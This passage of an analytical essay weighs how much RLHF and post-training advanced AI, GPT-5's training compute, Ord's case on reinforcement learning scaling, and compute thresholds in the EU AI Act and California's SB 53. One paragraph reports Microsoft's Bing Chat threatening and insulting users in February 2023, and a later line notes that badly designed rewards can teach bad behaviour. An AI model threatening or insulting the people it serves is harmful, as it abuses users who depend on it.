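Habryka and Christiano both made clear that all these numbers are guesses, but they still narrow the dispute. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, it sped up AI by one or two months. On Christiano's view, it probably sped up AI by days.

Later evidence favours Christiano on how replaceable RLHF was. LIMA, a model from May 2023, was trained without reinforcement learning, yet people usually liked its answers at least as much as text-davinci-003's. Its base model was newer, but a pleasant chatbot evidently did not require RLHF. It is less clear whether a large company would have been willing to release a chatbot trained without it. LIMA often gave unsafe answers to malicious requests, and Habryka's argument was mostly about preventing bad answers.

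He found an example in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became notorious in February 2023 for threatening and insulting users. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign of what happens without RLHF. Others in the discussion thought that Microsoft had used poor data, since text-davinci-002 had not had RLHF either and did not tend to repeat itself as Bing Chat did. Microsoft has not published enough about the training to show which explanation is right.

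Other groups were close behind. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Habryka wanted examples from people with no connection to Christiano's work, and these don't quite qualify. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had started OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models. But Sparrow and Claude do show that by late 2022 the method no longer depended on one company.

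GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have caused the same public excitement on its own, ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by at most 15 weeks. The effect on AI development would be smaller, because developers were already working on better models. The public excitement could have been delayed longer if, without ChatGPT, OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, as it had done with GPT-3.5 for most of a year without much public notice.

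R1 is another reason to doubt that such gaps close as soon as the information is public, because V3's training cost had been available for a month before investors reacted to it. A popular product can therefore determine when people notice, and their response may depend on who else is ready to act. Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and Habryka worried most about this kind of race between large companies.

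## GPT-5 and the limits of measuring AI by training compute

Unlike ChatGPT and R1, which surprised people who had expected little, GPT-5 disappointed many people with high expectations when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. It was also probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Forecasters and lawmakers had long used training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, but large gains from post-training make it less reliable.

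### How much compute GPT-5 took

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) infers that GPT-4.5 very likely used more, mainly from the costs and results of pre-training and post-training at the time.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. By Epoch's estimate, developers using them could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match it for about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because the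 experiments would have taken too long while competitors were catching up.

The dollar figures are only illustrative. A footnote gives GPT-4.5's expected cost as slightly below the roughly $500 million that Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which is hard to reconcile with the $200 million figure. The tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies by benchmark. The argument shows that OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute and had good reasons to try, but this is weaker evidence than a measurement of GPT-5's training compute.

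The estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. And if a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count too.

Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the pattern. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and further growth would then be expensive.

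### Why the release looked like a stall

OpenAI had trained each whole-number GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. The launch also went badly. Sam Altman said the system that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model had broken on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, which Willison called a surprise, and restored it for paying users after complaints.

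The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker that month whether AI might not get much better. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, which can be useful but won't turn a family car into a Ferrari. This argument uses the elicitation view to make a forecast. If post-training only makes better use of what a base model already has, progress should slow once base models stop improving.

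People who had used OpenAI's reasoning models also had less reason to be surprised by GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's table, o3, released less than four months before GPT-5, scores 147, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. GPT-5 therefore scores only 3 points higher than o3, but 24 points higher than GPT-4.

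GPT-5's launch did not mark the start of a plateau, as scores on the index kept rising. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, and Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. Scores rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and another 24 in the next 15 months. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, 115, implies slower progress before GPT-5 than after it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

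### How much of the progress came from post-training

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
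|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. o3 also uses far more computation per answer, but it needed training to use that computation well. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This is good evidence that post-training drove most of the progress in the best reasoning models from late 2024 to early 2025.

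An equal loss and a much higher score don't show whether the training added new capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. The results are consistent with that view, but also with reinforcement learning teaching the model new ways of combining steps. Neither company has published how often the base models solve the same problems given many attempts.

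Pretraining then improved much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining still produces gains. So the gains of 2026 came from both kinds of training, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Progress on the index accelerated much less than the fall in loss, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

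Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that separate trend lines for ordinary and reasoning models fit best on three of four measures, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Those three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. Several things also changed at once, including the amount of computation per answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first o1 model came out, so reasoning models may not fully explain it.

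### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains would soon require much more compute. He used two OpenAI charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for each answer. Accuracy rose in both, but with compute on a logarithmic scale, the line for training was about half as steep. If 100 times more compute per answer raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, the same rise through training alone takes about 100², or 10,000, times more training compute.

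Ord then compared this with pretraining. Other work suggested that using 1,000 times more compute per answer improved performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, the usual increase between GPT generations. By the same rule, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow by a factor of 1,000², or one million, to give the same improvement.

The early growth in reinforcement learning added little to total compute because it started from a small base. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 unit of compute and pretraining takes 100. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by only 9%. Raising it from 10 to 100 increases the total by 82%, and raising it again to 1,000 makes the total 5.5 times as large.

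In another essay, Ord gives a reason for the poor scaling. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may generate tens of thousands of tokens and then receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

The arithmetic of the growing budget is sound, and Epoch AI makes much the same point. The million-fold figure has much weaker support. It depends on one model, one contest and charts without numbers on their compute axes. It also assumes that the method stays the same, while Epoch AI cites evidence that better reinforcement-learning algorithms can make the curve steeper. The progress of 2026 does not settle the matter, because base models improved at the same time. Those improvements may even fit Ord's argument, since developers would have had more reason to work on pretraining again if gains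 from reinforcement learning took more compute.

### Doing more with the same compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same capability. This applies the idea behind compute-equivalent gain to the whole field over time. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates that mostly put the yearly gain between 3 and 20 times, with error ranges from barely above 1 to about 300. The essay's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

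The estimates are so uncertain partly because companies rarely publish their compute, and partly because researchers must assume how compute, time and ability are related. One common assumption is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Without it, one well-known estimate could be up to nine times smaller.

"Algorithmic progress" is also a misleading name, because much of the gain probably comes from better training data. Some of the rest comes from a few changes that help more as models grow. In one set of experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The other large contribution was Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text. Both improve pretraining, which most yearly estimates largely reflect because so little is public about the compute used afterwards. For post-training,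 the essay cites a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

In a rare direct disclosure, Anthropic has since reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Willison quotes Ethan Mollick as saying that Anthropic told him in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

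Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Compute would still matter a lot, because finding better methods takes experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and the compute count for one model leaves out most of this work. Using more compute in a single run also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, despite its record amount of pretraining data, was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

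### Laws that count operations

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models need special safety measures.

| Law | Line | Post-training in the count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before release | duties since August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer | in force since January 2026 |

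EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the model's provider must assess and reduce serious dangers. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users. California requires developers above its threshold to publish information about new frontier models and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to 机器之心.

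Both counts include post-training but weight every operation equally, so a large gain in capability from a little post-training barely changes them. By the usual formula, pretraining the base model of DeepSeek's R1 took 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The later stages brought R1's performance up to o1's but added only about 5% in computing time, so R1 stayed below both thresholds.

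Efficiency gains also change how strict a fixed compute threshold is, even if the law isn't amended. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The same drop would take one year at a tenfold annual rate and a little over three years at a twofold rate. More models of a given ability then fall below the threshold, although growing budgets can bring others above it.

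McCandlish says this has already happened. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his argument that relying only on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold had left an incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers.

### The one-third rule

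Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. DeepSeek used about that third to pretrain V3.

The rule is easy to test on earlier cases by imagining that an outside company had done the tuning.

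| Tuning | Share of original compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, by counting tokens | 0.31% | no |
| InstructGPT, by OpenAI's figures | about 1.8% | no |
| R1, all stages after V3-Base | about 5% | no |
| Codex, 100 billion tokens of code | about 33% | borderline |

InstructGPT's tuning had a large effect on raters' preferences, but it would have needed roughly 20 to 110 times as much compute to reach the threshold, depending on which estimate of its compute share is right. Only Codex comes near the threshold. The rule therefore gives almost no indication of how much a modification changes what a model can do.

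The main purpose of the one-third threshold is to determine who is legally responsible. Thousands of companies tune open models for narrow uses, and a threshold of 0.3% would turn many of them into providers with their own paperwork. The original provider keeps its duties either way. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach a third. The resulting gap is most serious when someone adds a dangerous skill to an open model with little compute, because the original provider may have no control over that version. A rule based on the modification's purpose, or on tests of the modified model, would fit this case better.

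### A buffer for later gains

A model that passes every test before release may become more capable afterwards, as users find better prompts, connect it to tools or fine-tune it. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer. A developer would estimate how much these techniques could improve a model while it is in use, and release it only if it tested at least that far below a dangerous level of ability.

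Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the level of ability that 10²⁶ training operations produce with today's methods. Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic an informal estimate that post-training improvements are equivalent to tripling training compute each year. If that is right, improvements over two years of use could have the same effect as 9 times the compute. To keep the model below the dangerous level for those two years, the developer would have to stop training at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. For open models, the developer would have to allow for improvements indefinitely, because nobody can recall the weights.

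The buffer's size is hard to choose. Individual post-training techniques usually gave gains of 5 to 30 times, but InstructGPT's ranged from almost nothing to more than 130 times, depending on the test. A single buffer would be too small for some abilities and needlessly restrictive for others. It makes more sense to set one for each dangerous ability, after testers have tuned and prompted the model as well as they can. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after an assessment and for tests that fail to bring out all a model can do.

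### Why keep a compute threshold at all

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished or partly finished model. Compute is also fairly easy to verify, and a threshold exempts the great majority of developers, who use far less compute than the threshold. Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute to pick out models for closer examination, and should base safety requirements on what those models can do.

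This defence is consistent with much of the evidence above. With the same data and methods, more compute still usually produces a better model, so it remains sensible to examine the largest runs. But a filter is useful only if it catches most of the models that need examining, and judging by Kaplan's figures, 10²⁶ is now too high for that.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold would burden smaller companies and help the largest ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts the threshold about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, which is roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs. The gap is much smaller for the Claude models Kaplan describes. Applying the lower threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would also address much of the objection, provided the law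 defines "large" by revenue or total spending.

Pretraining loss is another possible measure. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits on loss that they will not pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would account for better pretraining methods, which a compute threshold cannot do. Kaplan objects that they would miss reinforcement learning. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse, and a limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach bad behaviour. Kaplan would track the loss as an early warning, alongside tests of the finished models and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

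In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a simple example of how to cheat such a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text with a Z in it. They still favour a limit, with auditors to catch such tricks, because it would slow development somewhat. They doubt it would be enough for long, because they find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher.
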